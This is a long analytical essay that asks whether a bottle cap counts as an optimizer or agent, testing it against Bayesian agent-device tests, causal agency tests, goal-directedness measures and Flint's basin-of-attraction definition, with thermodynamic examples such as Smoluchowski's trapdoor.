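Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They start with even odds that a system is a *device*, which they describe by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or an *agent*, which they describe by the goal it pursues. The device side includes many possible rules, and the agent side includes many possible goals, each combined with different rates of error. Each rule or goal gives the observed behavior some probability. A weighted average on each side gives the two totals that go into Bayes' theorem:

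P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

One test of this view used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The test compared two descriptions of the triangle: a device, which could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, and an agent, which could head for any of the balloons. The probability that the triangle was an agent was less than one in 200 million when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and 99.9% when it went straight to a balloon. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the test still rated it as almost certainly an agent, because that balloon was so hard to reach.

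Orseau and colleagues' experiment classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. They argue that a simple reactive rule removes the appearance of a goal, though they acknowledge that one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls. The experiment doesn't fully test this argument, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals an agent could have.

Oddly, their formulas give a bottle cap even odds of being an agent or a device, however many hours it holds. Suppose that in each hour the cap could either hold or let go, and that it holds for ten hours. If it is a device, it has a fixed but unknown tendency to hold, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand, so the probability of ten holds in a row is 1/11. If it is an agent, its goal is to keep the water in, but it errs at an unknown rate, again with every value equally likely beforehand.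 Holding is always the right choice, so the probability of ten correct choices is also 1/11.

The result changes if the bottle stands upright for five hours and lies on its side for five. The devices in the grid experiment have a separate tendency for each situation, so the probability of two runs of five holds under the device hypothesis is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. Under the agent hypothesis it is still 1/11, so the probability that the cap is an agent rises to 77%. Doing the same thing in every situation makes the cap look more like an agent, which is surely wrong.

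Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version that avoids this. It gives each rule or goal a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter descriptions count for more. If "always hold" takes 5 bits and "keep the water in" takes 10, and both predict the behavior perfectly, the device explanation is favored 32 to 1. These lengths are invented, but "always hold" is about as short as a rule can be. The reasoning resembles the description-length argument that excludes the cap from Yudkowsky's optimization processes.

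Even if the method gives the right answer for caps, it does not make the distinction Filan wanted between controllers that consist of fixed responses and controllers that compare actions by a metric of their own. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network can play well by responding directly to each position, without searching through future moves. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so they think the network strongly invites the intentional stance. A controller that consists of fixed responses could count as an agent for the same reason.

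### Whether the cap would change if the bottle did

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this method. When a system has only a few possible behaviors, a goal can't make the description shorter, which is roughly why the cap's odds stayed even. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent for producing a good result by accident. The paper's example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

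"Discovering Agents" proposes instead that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it is not an agent.

Their formal test uses a causal model, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones affect which. Each ordinary variable also has a *mechanism* variable, which represents the rule that determines it. For a bottle cap, the ordinary variables could be the cap's width and whether the water stays in. The water's rule is that it stays in if the cap fits the neck. The cap's rule is whatever gave the cap its width. The test then has two main steps:

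1. Change the water's rule, for example by widening the neck, and check whether the cap's rule changes in response.
2. Make the cap's width irrelevant to the water, and check whether that response disappears. If it does, the cap's width was responding because of its effect on the water.

If the model leaves out the design process, the cap fails at the first step, because a finished cap for a 28-millimeter neck stays the same width when someone widens the neck to 38 millimeters. The model therefore contains no decisions, and so no agent.

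The result changes if the model includes the factory. Once its designers learn about the wider neck, they make wider caps. If the bottles came sealed some other way, so that caps made no difference to the water, the designers would have no reason to match the caps to the neck. Both steps succeed, and the cap together with its design process counts as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat. An existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Thermostats and caps therefore get the same result under this test, although only the thermostat senses anything. A boulder that dams a stream is not an agent even with its whole history included, because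 nobody would have chosen a different boulder for a wider stream.

The model also affects which objective the designers appear to have. Suppose they care whether the water stays in only because leaky bottles don't sell. If the model includes sales, a further step in the test cuts the connection between leaks and sales. The designers then stop responding to leaks, which shows that sales were the objective. If the model leaves sales out, keeping the water in becomes the objective. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or an objective depends on the choice of variables.

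Under this test, a controller's training process usually counts as an agent but the finished controller does not, because a frozen controller won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. But some finished programs do adapt. A chess program that reads the rules from a file would play differently if someone changed the rules and updated the file, whereas a table of memorized moves would not. The test could therefore distinguish a program that searches from a table that copies its moves, which you couldn't do by watching ordinary games. It would still miss a controller that searches with a fixed model of the world and can't learn that the world has changed.

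### Scoring how well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) returned to a definition based on prediction, although two of them had also worked on *Discovering Agents*. They objected that the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. People can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the earlier paper's test finds an agent only in the version that includes them.

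Their own measure is a matter of degree. To score a system for a goal, they imagine an agent that pursues the goal with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. They choose the level of competence that best predicts the system's behavior, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

score = average log-probability of the behavior, given the goal − log(1 / number of options)

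In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

A bottle cap with only one possible action also scores zero, because the goal-based prediction and the random guess are both certain to be right. But if the cap has two options, holding the water in and letting it go, it always holds the water in and scores 0.69, the same as the mouse that always gets the cheese. The score therefore depends on whether letting go counts as something the cap could have done, which the formula doesn't specify.

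MacDermott and colleagues recognize that some choices make the measure trivial, because any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, which is the problem Dennett raised with the lectern. They avoid this by scoring a system only on things other than its own actions. That excludes the lectern, whose supposed goal was just to stay where it was, but not the cap, because the cap affects the water, which is separate from it.

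One of their theorems shows that if a system affects one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the nearer effect as for the more distant one. So if the liver affects Filan's bank balance only through his health, health is at least as good a candidate for its goal. This supports the reader who suggested calling the liver a health optimizer, but it also confirms that reader's worry. Blood chemistry is at least as good a candidate as health for the same reason, and applying the theorem repeatedly leads back toward the liver's own immediate actions.

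### Goals that fit anything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that the lectern's problem applies to every system. They describe a system's supposed beliefs and goal together as an imaginary environment that sometimes signals success. The system fits the description if its behavior gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once there. The imaginary environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, because the system might have false beliefs.

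Every system can be described as behaving optimally for some goal in some environment. If success never depends on what the system does, all behavior is equally good. A deterministic system's behavior is also the *only* best choice in at least one environment, where doing anything else makes success impossible. A bottle cap that always holds is therefore perfectly rational if it is described as believing that letting go even once would rule out success.

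McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of no-go theorem, and say it challenges methods that try to identify agents from their behavior, such as that of Orseau and colleagues. The challenge is limited because a goal tailored to a system's exact behavior, though it always exists, may take a long description, and Orseau and colleagues can give such goals very little weight. The theorem does show that any such method depends on how it weights goals. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework can't yet identify which descriptions are better or more natural, which is part of Dennett's idea. They suspect that the answer involves limits on what a system can remember or compute.

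Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that nobody can call something an agent without first making four choices, which they call a reference frame. Each choice affects the cap:

- **Where the system ends.** It could be the cap alone, or the cap and its designer.
- **What counts as the source of an action.** They say a wall is not really the source when a wrecking ball knocks it over, because the energy comes from the ball. The cap's push on the water likewise comes from the water's push on the cap.
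- **Which goals are meaningful.** A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- **Which changes count as adapting.** A cap pushes harder when the water does, but it follows the same fixed rule throughout.

With suitable choices, a cap could count as an agent. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, although they also suggest that people might choose between frames by how well the frames predict or explain. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. They make a good case that each choice matters, but that doesn't make every choice equally reasonable. An object's speed also depends on a reference frame, yet it has a definite value in any given frame.

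### Someone who has the source code

Filan objected that, under definitions based on prediction, a controller would stop being an optimizer for anyone who could compute its behavior from the source code.

Dennett had considered a similar objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If Martians could predict everything people do by tracking every particle, they would have no need to think about beliefs or desires. It would then seem that, from the Martians' point of view, people have no beliefs. Dennett found it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He answered that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

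The Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while dialing to order 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern unless they saw that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagined a contest in which a Martian and a human overhear a woman on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

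The same reply works for source code. Someone who can compute every move of a chess program can still notice that "it wants to win" predicts a great deal from very little information, and that the same is true of many programs with quite different code. Ascribing a goal to a bottle cap has no comparable advantage, because the mechanical description is just as short.

The reply is harder to defend once someone has to measure each description's complexity. Orseau and colleagues point out that if only length counts, a mechanical description never needs to be much longer than a goal-based one, since it can include a general program for working out what an agent with a given goal would do. Counting computing time as well weakens this result. They also suggest that the weights could depend on an observer's background knowledge and computing power. A more powerful observer might then get a different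 answer, which would bring back part of Filan's objection.

Filan needs to check a controller before running it. Dennett's reply doesn't help with this either, because a pattern in the controller's behavior is hard to find without running it or working out what it would do. The test in *Discovering Agents* may do better, since Kenton and colleagues say people can sometimes apply it to a system's architecture instead of running experiments.

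### Whether optimizers exist only for observers

A commenter on Filan's post went further and claimed that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. The commenter compared bacteria with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which appear, move toward lower pressure, grow, split, merge and vanish at the surface. Described from the outside, the bubbles sound a lot like bacteria, yet nobody minds turning off the stove. The commenter thought this was mainly because people know how bubbles work and can make more whenever they like. On this view, something seems like an agent only until people understand it well enough to reproduce it.

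Filan answered that even if he fully understood a system that runs the UCB algorithm and could reproduce it, it would still seem to him to be an optimization algorithm. UCB ("upper confidence bound") is a method for repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. It adds a bonus to each option's average payoff so far, with a larger bonus for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. The method fits in a few lines of code, so a lack of understanding can't explain why people call it an optimizer.

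The commenter's claim was about how things seem, but it also included an explanation, that things seem like agents because people don't understand them. UCB is a good counterexample to that explanation, even if it only shows how things seem to Filan. The explanation doesn't fit the bottle cap and the thermostat either, since an engineer can understand both completely and still think that only the thermostat is steering toward anything.

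## Whether the missing basin is a fact about the cap or a choice of description

Flint excludes the capped bottle because its basin of attraction is no larger than its target configuration set. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory objected that the two sets are equal only because Flint defined the basin that way. Her colleague Aryeh Englander posted her comments below *The ground of optimization*. She saw no reason the basin couldn't be every arrangement of the water, inside the bottle or out. The basin would then be larger than the target set, as the definition requires, and whether the system counts as optimizing would depend on whether water outside the bottle tends to end up inside. She suggested that a proper description should always start from a set of states larger than the target set, and that we should then judge from the system's behavior whether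 it is optimizing.

### A cap that lets water in but not out

The researcher imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a special cap that lets water molecules in but never out. Molecules bounce around the room until, sooner or later, each one hits the cap, passes through and stays in the bottle. If the description allows the water to start anywhere in the room, this bottle is an optimizing system, because all the water ends up inside it regardless of where it started. A bottle with an ordinary cap is not, because molecules that hit the cap from outside bounce off. But if the basin includes only arrangements with the water already inside, neither bottle counts as an optimizing system, even though the one with the special cap collects all the water in the room.

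The objection is right about the one-way cap but changes nothing for the ordinary one. In dynamical systems theory, once someone has chosen the configuration space and the target set, the basin is fixed as the set of states that lead to the target, and people have to find it by observation or calculation. Flint's configuration space already included water outside the bottle. An ordinary cap doesn't bring that water back, so Flint's basin is correct for an ordinary cap, although Flint listed it as part of the setup and didn't derive it. The same basin would be wrong for a one-way cap.

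### Both caps in the ten-parcel model

So far, parcels that leave the ten-parcel bottle never return, and that assumption alone rules out convergence on a full bottle. A fairer test gives each parcel outside a 0.001 probability per hour of drifting back into the open bottle, while each parcel inside still leaves with probability 0.1. These figures suit water vapor in a sealed room with a hundred times the bottle's volume. Molecules in the bottle are always close to the opening, so they reach it much more often than molecules in the room do.

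An ordinary cap is an obstacle in both directions. If it makes leaving a hundred times less likely, it makes entering a hundred times less likely too. The long-run share of the water inside is

share inside = chance of entering / (chance of entering + chance of leaving)

and dividing both chances by 100 doesn't change it.

| Bottle | Chance of leaving, per hour | Chance of entering, per hour | Long-run share inside | Time to get halfway there |
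|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1% | 6.5 hours |
| Ordinary cap | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 1% | 29 days |
| One-way cap | 0 | 0.001 | 100% | 29 days |

A bottle with an ordinary cap therefore ends up in the same state whether it starts full or empty, and the cap changes only how long the water takes to reach that state. After a year the bottle holds about a tenth of a parcel on average, just like an open bottle. By then, the chance of finding all ten parcels inside at any given moment is about one in 10²⁰.

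Suppose all ten parcels start outside the bottle with the one-way cap. The first arrives after about 100 hours on average, because any of the ten could be first. Once nine are in, the last takes another 1,000 hours on average. The average wait for all ten is 1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 2,900 hours (four months). If someone then takes a parcel out, it returns after about six weeks on average. This bottle meets every clause of Flint's definition.

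A ten-hour test of only full bottles would barely distinguish the two caps, because the one-way cap would keep all ten parcels every time and the ordinary cap would do so 90% of the time. The researcher was right that the test has to include starting points outside the target set.

### Why a passive one-way cap can't work

In 1912 Marian Smoluchowski discussed a device like the one-way cap, a tiny trapdoor between two chambers of gas that opens only to the left. Molecules coming from the right should push it open and pass through, while those from the left should push it shut.

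If such a door worked, gas would build up on the left without any work being done. Bennett points out in *Demons, Engines and the Second Law* (1987) that the door could replace the gasoline-powered compressor that supplies a pneumatic drill. The drill would run on heat from the surrounding air, so the door would conserve energy but violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total disorder of the universe can't decrease.

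Bennett also explains why the door itself fails. Its spring has to be weak, or a single molecule couldn't push it open. But molecules keep hitting the door until it has about as much random motion as they do, and it then swings open and shut by itself. While it is open, molecules pass in both directions. As it slams shut, it sometimes hits a molecule in front of it and knocks it from left to right. This is the reverse of a molecule pushing its way in from right to left. At a uniform temperature and pressure, both events happen equally often, so the door has no one-way effect.

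According to *Maxwell's demon through the looking glass*, Smoluchowski gave no detailed calculations to prove the point, and following the door's motion analytically is difficult. Skordos and Zurek (1991) simulated it in *Maxwell's Demon, Rectifiers, and the Second Law*. Their gas was made of 20 to 500 disks that moved on a plane and collided like billiard balls. It filled two chambers of equal size, with a sliding door over the opening between them. One stop at the dividing wall and another inside the left chamber allowed the door to open only to the left.

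The door worked well when Skordos and Zurek kept the gas denser on one side by continually moving molecules that reached the far wall of one chamber into the other. With 500 molecules, 22 times as many got through per second in the easy direction as in the hard one. *Illusory cracks in the second law of thermodynamics in quantum nanoelectronics* (2023) calls this kind of trapdoor arguably the simplest example of a diode, a component that current flows through more easily in one direction. A diode still needs something else to drive the current.

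Left alone with 20 molecules, the door did not collect them on one side. On average, 48.6% of the molecules were in the left chamber. Evenly spread gas would give 48.4%, slightly less than half because the door takes up some of the space on the left. Skordos and Zurek also added a second, uncovered hole in the wall. If the door had been pumping molecules to the left, they would have flowed back through this hole, but no such flow appeared.

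These results also justify why the ten-parcel model divides the chances of leaving and entering by the same number for the ordinary cap. In a room at one temperature, a passive cap that slowed leaving more than entering would be a weak one-way cap, and would be impossible for the same reason. The ordinary cap's failure in the model therefore doesn't depend on a convenient assumption.

### What an energy source changes

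Skordos and Zurek then cooled the door. Whenever the door was near its closed position, their program repeatedly halved its speed and returned the lost energy to the gas. They also made the door ten times lighter than a molecule, so that a single molecule hitting it from the right could open it. The door's temperature averaged 11 kelvins while the gas was at 270, and about 76% of the molecules gathered on the left, even though an uncovered hole let them drift back.

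Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2007), in *Maxwell's demon and Smoluchowski's trap door*, found much the same with a hinged door on a spring, whose temperature they controlled by connecting it to another door in a third chamber. The door produced no temperature difference between the two sides when it was as warm as the gas, but it collected molecules on the left when it was much colder. When it was hotter than the gas, the left chamber ended up with fewer molecules, even though the door was in the same position.

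Keeping a door colder than the gas around it takes energy, as in a refrigerator. With a supply of energy, a cap can work one way without sensing or deciding anything. Flint agreed that a container would be an optimizing system if it evaporated water poured anywhere into it and condensed the water in a central area. A cold bottle in a warm, damp room works similarly, because vapor condenses in it as long as it stays cold.

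Even a ball in a valley comes to rest only because friction turns its motion into heat. Paul Christiano noted in a comment that a fixed amount of energy can warm the surroundings in vastly more ways than it can keep the ball moving or hold it away from the bottom. If the description includes the vibrations of every atom, nearly all the possible states have the ball at the bottom and everything slightly warmer, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin.

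Another commenter concluded that no closed physical system meets Flint's definition. Flint had already suggested assuming an outside power source for each system. Thomas Kwa, who also commented, thought this would work if the system also had somewhere to put its entropy. Kwa reckoned that a system that narrows its possible states by some number of bits has to get rid of at least that many bits of entropy. If the ten parcels were single molecules, gathering them from the whole room would narrow each one's possible positions to 1/101 of what they were, or about 67 bits for all ten.

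A basin larger than its target set therefore always depends on a description that leaves out where the heat goes, so basins are partly a matter of choice. But once we choose to track only the water's position, it is a fact that a powered one-way cap gathers water into the bottle and an ordinary cap does not, however much we enlarge the set of starting points.

### An empty bottle as the target

Under the wider description, bottles with ordinary caps do converge on being almost empty. Flint's reply about the universe as a whole, that its supposed target takes up nearly all the possible configurations, also applies here. Counted by volume, 90.5% of the ways to scatter ten parcels over the bottle and the room leave the bottle empty. In the long run, the model bottle is empty 90.5% of the time, with or without a cap. This matches what chance alone would produce, so nothing has steered the water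 out.

This reply depends on how people count states. If each of the 1,024 arrangements of parcels inside and outside the bottle counts equally, an empty bottle is just as rare as a full one, and drying out looks like an achievement of nearly 10 bits. Counting by volume has a good physical basis for a gas, because a molecule left to itself spends equal time in equal volumes. The right way to count is less obvious for other systems.

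The commenter Chantiel, who raised the case of water drying out of a bottle cap, doubted that entropy could separate optimizers from other systems. In a sealed container, the vapor might condense into a puddle as orderly as the original water. People and robots also raise the entropy around them by giving off heat when they work, so a rule that excluded everything that raises entropy would exclude them too. Flint's comparison of the target set with the basin avoids this problem because it concerns the range of final states, not the heat produced along the way.

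Chantiel then gave the examples of a leaf that turns yellow in the sun, a knife that gets duller with use and a spaceship leaving Earth. Flint's reply handles the knife and the spaceship fairly well, because metal can form a dull edge in far more ways than a sharp one, and most of space is far from Earth. The leaf is a harder case, because nobody can tell by looking at it whether its atoms could form more yellow leaves than green ones.

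### Deciding what counts as a perturbation

The Johns Hopkins researcher also questioned how people decide which influences belong to a system and which disturb it from outside. Flint had denied that a satellite is an optimizing system. She answered that drag will eventually bring it down, so it does tend toward a target state, burnt debris on the ground. For that target, drag is part of the system and any thrusters that correct the orbit are a perturbation. These roles are reversed if the target is the original orbit.

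She went further with Flint's billiard table, arguing that without friction nearly every ball would eventually fall into a pocket. Someone could therefore say that the table tends toward having all its balls in the pockets, and that friction is a perturbation that usually stops it. On this reading, an optimizing system might never reach its target.

We could likewise describe the helper who puts parcels of water back into an open bottle as part of a system that keeps the bottle full, or as an outsider interfering with a bottle that is drying out. The water moves the same way under both descriptions. But choosing a different description doesn't give the ordinary cap a basin. If we treat leaks as a perturbation, we get a perfect cap that never loses water, but even a perfect cap doesn't return a drop on the table to the bottle.

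### Adding variables to the description

Another commenter on *The ground of optimization* pointed out that any basin can be enlarged, without changing how the original system behaves, by adding dummy variables that reset to zero after each step. Suppose the description of a capped bottle also includes ten switches on the wall, each of which springs back to "off". The target set is now the states with the water inside and every switch off. The basin is larger because it includes the states with the water inside and the switches in any of their 1,024 combinations. The capped bottle now counts as an optimizing system, and adding more switches would make it look even stronger.

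The commenter suggested using Occam's razor to choose the simplest description, but expected the result to depend on what each observer already considers simple. Computer scientists have a partial solution to a similar problem. The length of the shortest program that prints a given text depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the text. The commenter hoped for a similar guarantee about optimizing systems but admitted it might be impossible.

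The switches are easier to deal with. They spring back with or without the cap, and the water is inside the bottle throughout both the basin and the target set. Looking at the water and the switches separately shows that only the switches converge. This check requires no judgment about simplicity, but it works only when the added variables don't affect the water.

The water's own motion is a real physical quantity, so it can't be dismissed as a dummy variable. If someone shakes a capped bottle and puts it down, the water swirls around and then settles. The states with the water inside and still are a small part of all the states with the water inside. Under a description that includes motion, the capped bottle is therefore an optimizing system for *still water in the bottle*, in the same weak sense as a ball in a valley. But friction and gravity do the settling, and although the water becomes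 still from many starting motions, it ends up inside only if it started inside.

### A guard that never has to restore anything

Requiring the basin to be larger than the target set can also exclude too much, such as the AI that guards a chess set only until somebody disturbs it. In a discussion of a rock in a box, Flint agreed that a system whose basin equals its target set has a degree of optimization of zero, so the AI would score zero no matter how many intruders it fought off.

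Adding the intruders to the description gives the AI a larger basin. Suppose the room has ten doors, and each door may or may not have an intruder at it. With the pieces in place, there are 1,024 possible patterns of intruders. The AI drives every intruder away, so all these patterns lead to the one state in which the pieces are in place and nobody is at the doors. The basin is therefore 1,024 times as large as the target set, a difference of 10 bits. It still excludes states with the pieces disturbed, but this is not an objection, since every basin has limits.

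For some threats to an ordinary capped bottle, adding more to the description does not enlarge the basin relative to the target set. If someone knocks the bottle over, the water stays in but the bottle stays on its side, so including its position makes no difference. Including a person who starts to unscrew the cap makes no difference either, because the cap does not drive the person away.

Ants are more of a problem. Suppose that each of ten thirsty ants may or may not be on the neck of the bottle, and that ants wander off when they can't find a way in. With the cap on, all 1,024 patterns of ants lead to the same result, with the water still in the bottle and no ants on it. Without the cap, the ants would climb in and drink. The capped bottle therefore gets the same 10 bits as the AI.

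A stricter rule could count only threats that would continue unless something turned them back. This would exclude the ants, which leave by themselves, and include the intruders, which the AI makes leave. It would also include splashes. When someone jolts a capped bottle, water can surge up the neck, and it would go over the rim if the cap didn't stop it. The water hits the cap, falls back and settles. So a description detailed enough to give the AI a larger basin also gives the capped bottle one, at least for splashes.

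Flint can accept this result because he treats optimization as a matter of degree. The AI can deal with an intruder who climbs through a window or brings a friend, while the cap stops only what a rigid seal can block. On this view, a capped bottle is a very weak optimizing system under a detailed description, much like a ball in a valley. To exclude it entirely, the definition would need a further condition, such as that a guard must sense the threats it deals with.

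The commenter who proposed the chess example thought that replacing the target set with a utility function would improve the definition. That depends on the function. If the function counts the hours the pieces have stayed in place, the AI raises it every hour, but a bottle cap just as steadily raises the number of hours the water has stayed in the bottle. Flint worried more generally that people can always find a ranking that a given system moves up. Every system would then be an optimizing system unless the definition restricted which rankings count.

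### Armstrong's superintelligent bottle cap

Responding to Filan's post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested comparing environments instead. He imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and has arms for manufacturing whatever it needs, so no human could expect to get it off. Armstrong considered this cap an optimizer. An ordinary cap also stays on its bottle, but he proposed that a genuine optimizer achieves its result in a much larger set of environments, including ones where someone is working against it.

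Under Flint's definition, whether the superintelligent cap is an optimizer depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants to *be* on the bottle, it will climb back after someone removes it, so its basin is larger than its target set. If it only wants to *stay* on, it may lose interest once it is off, like the AI with the chess set. Armstrong's criterion gives the same answer in both cases, because it doesn't compare the basin with the target set.

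Another commenter asked how Armstrong was counting and weighting the circumstances. In realistic conditions, boulders do better than individual people at some tasks. The weights can matter a lot. Suppose that out of 1,000 bottles in a warehouse, 990 stand undisturbed, nine fall over, and a thief tries to open one. If each bottle counts equally, ordinary caps do almost as well as superintelligent ones, staying on 999 bottles rather than all 1,000. If the three kinds of situation count equally, the ordinary cap succeeds in two out of three. If only the worst case counts, it fails. Armstrong thought his earlier work on comparing sets of environments was relevant, but he did not propose any weights in his reply.

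The superintelligent cap has a larger range than the ordinary one without any need for weights because, as Armstrong noted, it stays on wherever the ordinary cap does and elsewhere too. Ranking a boulder against a person who has promised to stay in one spot does require weights, because each stays put in some situations where the other doesn't. The boulder will still be there after a winter without food, but the person might talk a road crew out of clearing the site.

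Even when the ranking is clear, it may not measure optimization. A steel lid welded to a bottle stays on whenever a plastic cap would, and also when a thief tries to unscrew it. Thicker steel would withstand more attacks. By Armstrong's criterion, each of these changes makes the lid more of an optimizer, although it remains a passive constraint.

A defender of the criterion could add saws, acid and furnaces to the list of environments until no fixed material survives them all. A lid that still stayed on would have to do different things in different situations. Vanessa Kosoy comes closer to stating this in her review of *The ground of optimization*, where she requires an agent to succeed across a class of possible worlds. If the class includes only worlds that thick steel can withstand, the welded lid succeeds in all of them without learning anything. Kosoy also requires the agent to learn,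 which would exclude the welded lid, whereas counting the environments in which it stays on would not.

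## Whether the convergence test misclassifies designed tools

Flint's test excludes the screw cap, as most people think it should, but a test can get a single case right by luck. A good definition should also sensibly classify the many other things people make to bring about particular outcomes.

*The ground of optimization* barely discusses everyday tools. Flint writes that optimizing systems "are not something that are designed but are discovered", because the world already contains countless basins and people only move it into one of them. The Johns Hopkins researcher replied that a programmer had designed Flint's first example, the square-root program. She also thought that pretty much any control system meets his definition. Since Flint presents optimizing systems as a subset of AI systems, she asked whether people would have to count their thermostats as AI.

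### Eight tools

To test a tool, someone has to choose which state to track, which target to check for, and how to disturb the system.

- A self-closing cap has a hinged lid that a spring pulls shut.
- A cistern float valve controls the water in a toilet tank. A float rises with the water and closes the inlet at a set height.
- A fuse contains a thin wire that melts when the current exceeds a certain limit.
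- The first square-root routine is Flint's loop, which repeatedly improves a guess. The second uses tables of logarithms. It looks up the logarithm of 2 (0.30103), halves it (0.15052), and looks up the number with that logarithm (1.4142).

| Tool | State | Perturbation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Depth of the nail | Someone pulls the nail halfway out | Fails |
| Screw cap | Position of the water | Someone takes a drop out | Fails |
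| Self-closing cap | Angle of the lid | Someone pushes the lid open | Passes |
| Float valve with a water supply | Water level | Someone flushes the toilet | Passes |
| Thermostat with a heater | Room temperature | Someone briefly opens a window | Passes |
| Fuse | Current in the circuit | A fault sends the current above the limit | Passes |
| Square root by repeated guesses | Current guess | Someone overwrites the guess | Passes |
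| Square root from log tables | Half the logarithm | Someone overwrites that number | Fails |

The float valve and the thermostat are standard examples of machines with goals. Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do* uses a toilet tank as a first example of feedback control, followed by a car's cruise control. Principia Cybernetica treats the thermostat as the classic simple example. Its setting determines the preferred temperature, and drafts, open windows and the weather outside are the perturbations. Both devices correct deviations in only one direction. A float valve can't remove water that someone pours into the tank, and a heating thermostat can't cool a room in a heat wave.

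A fuse passes the convergence test only if a dead circuit satisfies the target. It passes for "no dangerous current", because any overload melts the wire and the current drops to zero. It fails for "the lamp is on and the wiring is safe", because nothing in the circuit replaces a melted fuse.

Besides robustness, Flint proposed comparing optimizing systems by *retargetability*, which is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. For example, changing a few memory registers could make a robot carry a vase to a different place. A digital thermostat is retargetable in the same way, because its target is a stored number. A commenter pointed out that someone can also retarget it by tampering with the sensor so that it reports lower temperatures. A float valve needs a larger mechanical adjustment, and the self-closing lid would need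 a new hinge.

*Duality* is how clearly people can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. The thermostat and heater are easy to separate from the air in the room, but a tree can't be divided this way. It can grow back from a stump, and Flint argues that neither its DNA nor any other part does the optimizing. Both measures help distinguish a thermostat from a spring, but neither affects whether a system passes the test.

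### Adding a spring

Suppose two bottle caps seal equally well, but one has a screw thread and the other has a hinge and a spring. It seems arbitrary that the screw cap should fail the test while the other passes because of a cheap spring.

The spring makes a practical difference. Suppose someone takes a sip from each of two ten-parcel bottles and forgets to close them. The bottle with the screw cap loses water at the open rate, so it has a 0.003% chance of still being full after ten hours. The spring closes the other bottle immediately, which gives it a 90% chance. Forgetting to close a bottle is a common perturbation, and only the self-closing cap corrects for it.

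However, the self-closing cap passes the test only when the target concerns its own lid. If the state is the position of the water, the self-closing cap fails, as the screw cap does, because neither returns spilled water to the bottle.

A commenter on Flint's essay noted that a bottle cap also "optimizes" for keeping its own shape. If someone squeezes it slightly, the plastic springs back, so many slightly squashed shapes lead to a single resting shape and the cap passes the test. The same is true of a hammer and most other solid objects. The commenter worried about a similar result for AI. A program might incidentally keep the average size of its network weights within some range, and the definition would count this as optimization, leaving people to decide whether it was as trivial as a cap keeping its shape. The commenter wanted an additional measure of how interesting a case of optimization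 is.

Flint can accept these results, as he does for a ball settling in a valley and as Dovetail's researchers do for simple attractors. But if nearly every solid object passes the test for some target, saying that an object passes is not very informative. The useful claim is that a system converges on a *particular* target. Both caps still fail when the target is "the water is in the bottle".

### Solving a problem in one step

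The log-table routine raises the opposite problem, because it finds the minimum of a function but fails the test. The objection in the comments on Flint's essay concerned programs that minimize a convex (bowl-shaped) function. To minimize (*x* − 3)², for example, a program can compute the slope, 2(*x* − 3), set it to zero, and return *x* = 3 without starting from a guess and improving it.

The commenter's main complaint was that Flint's definition requires time, whereas the usual statement of an optimization problem, "find the *x* that makes *f*(*x*) as large as possible", doesn't involve time. The commenter also described a system that optimizes without gradually improving anything, by testing many choices in parallel and then selecting the best.

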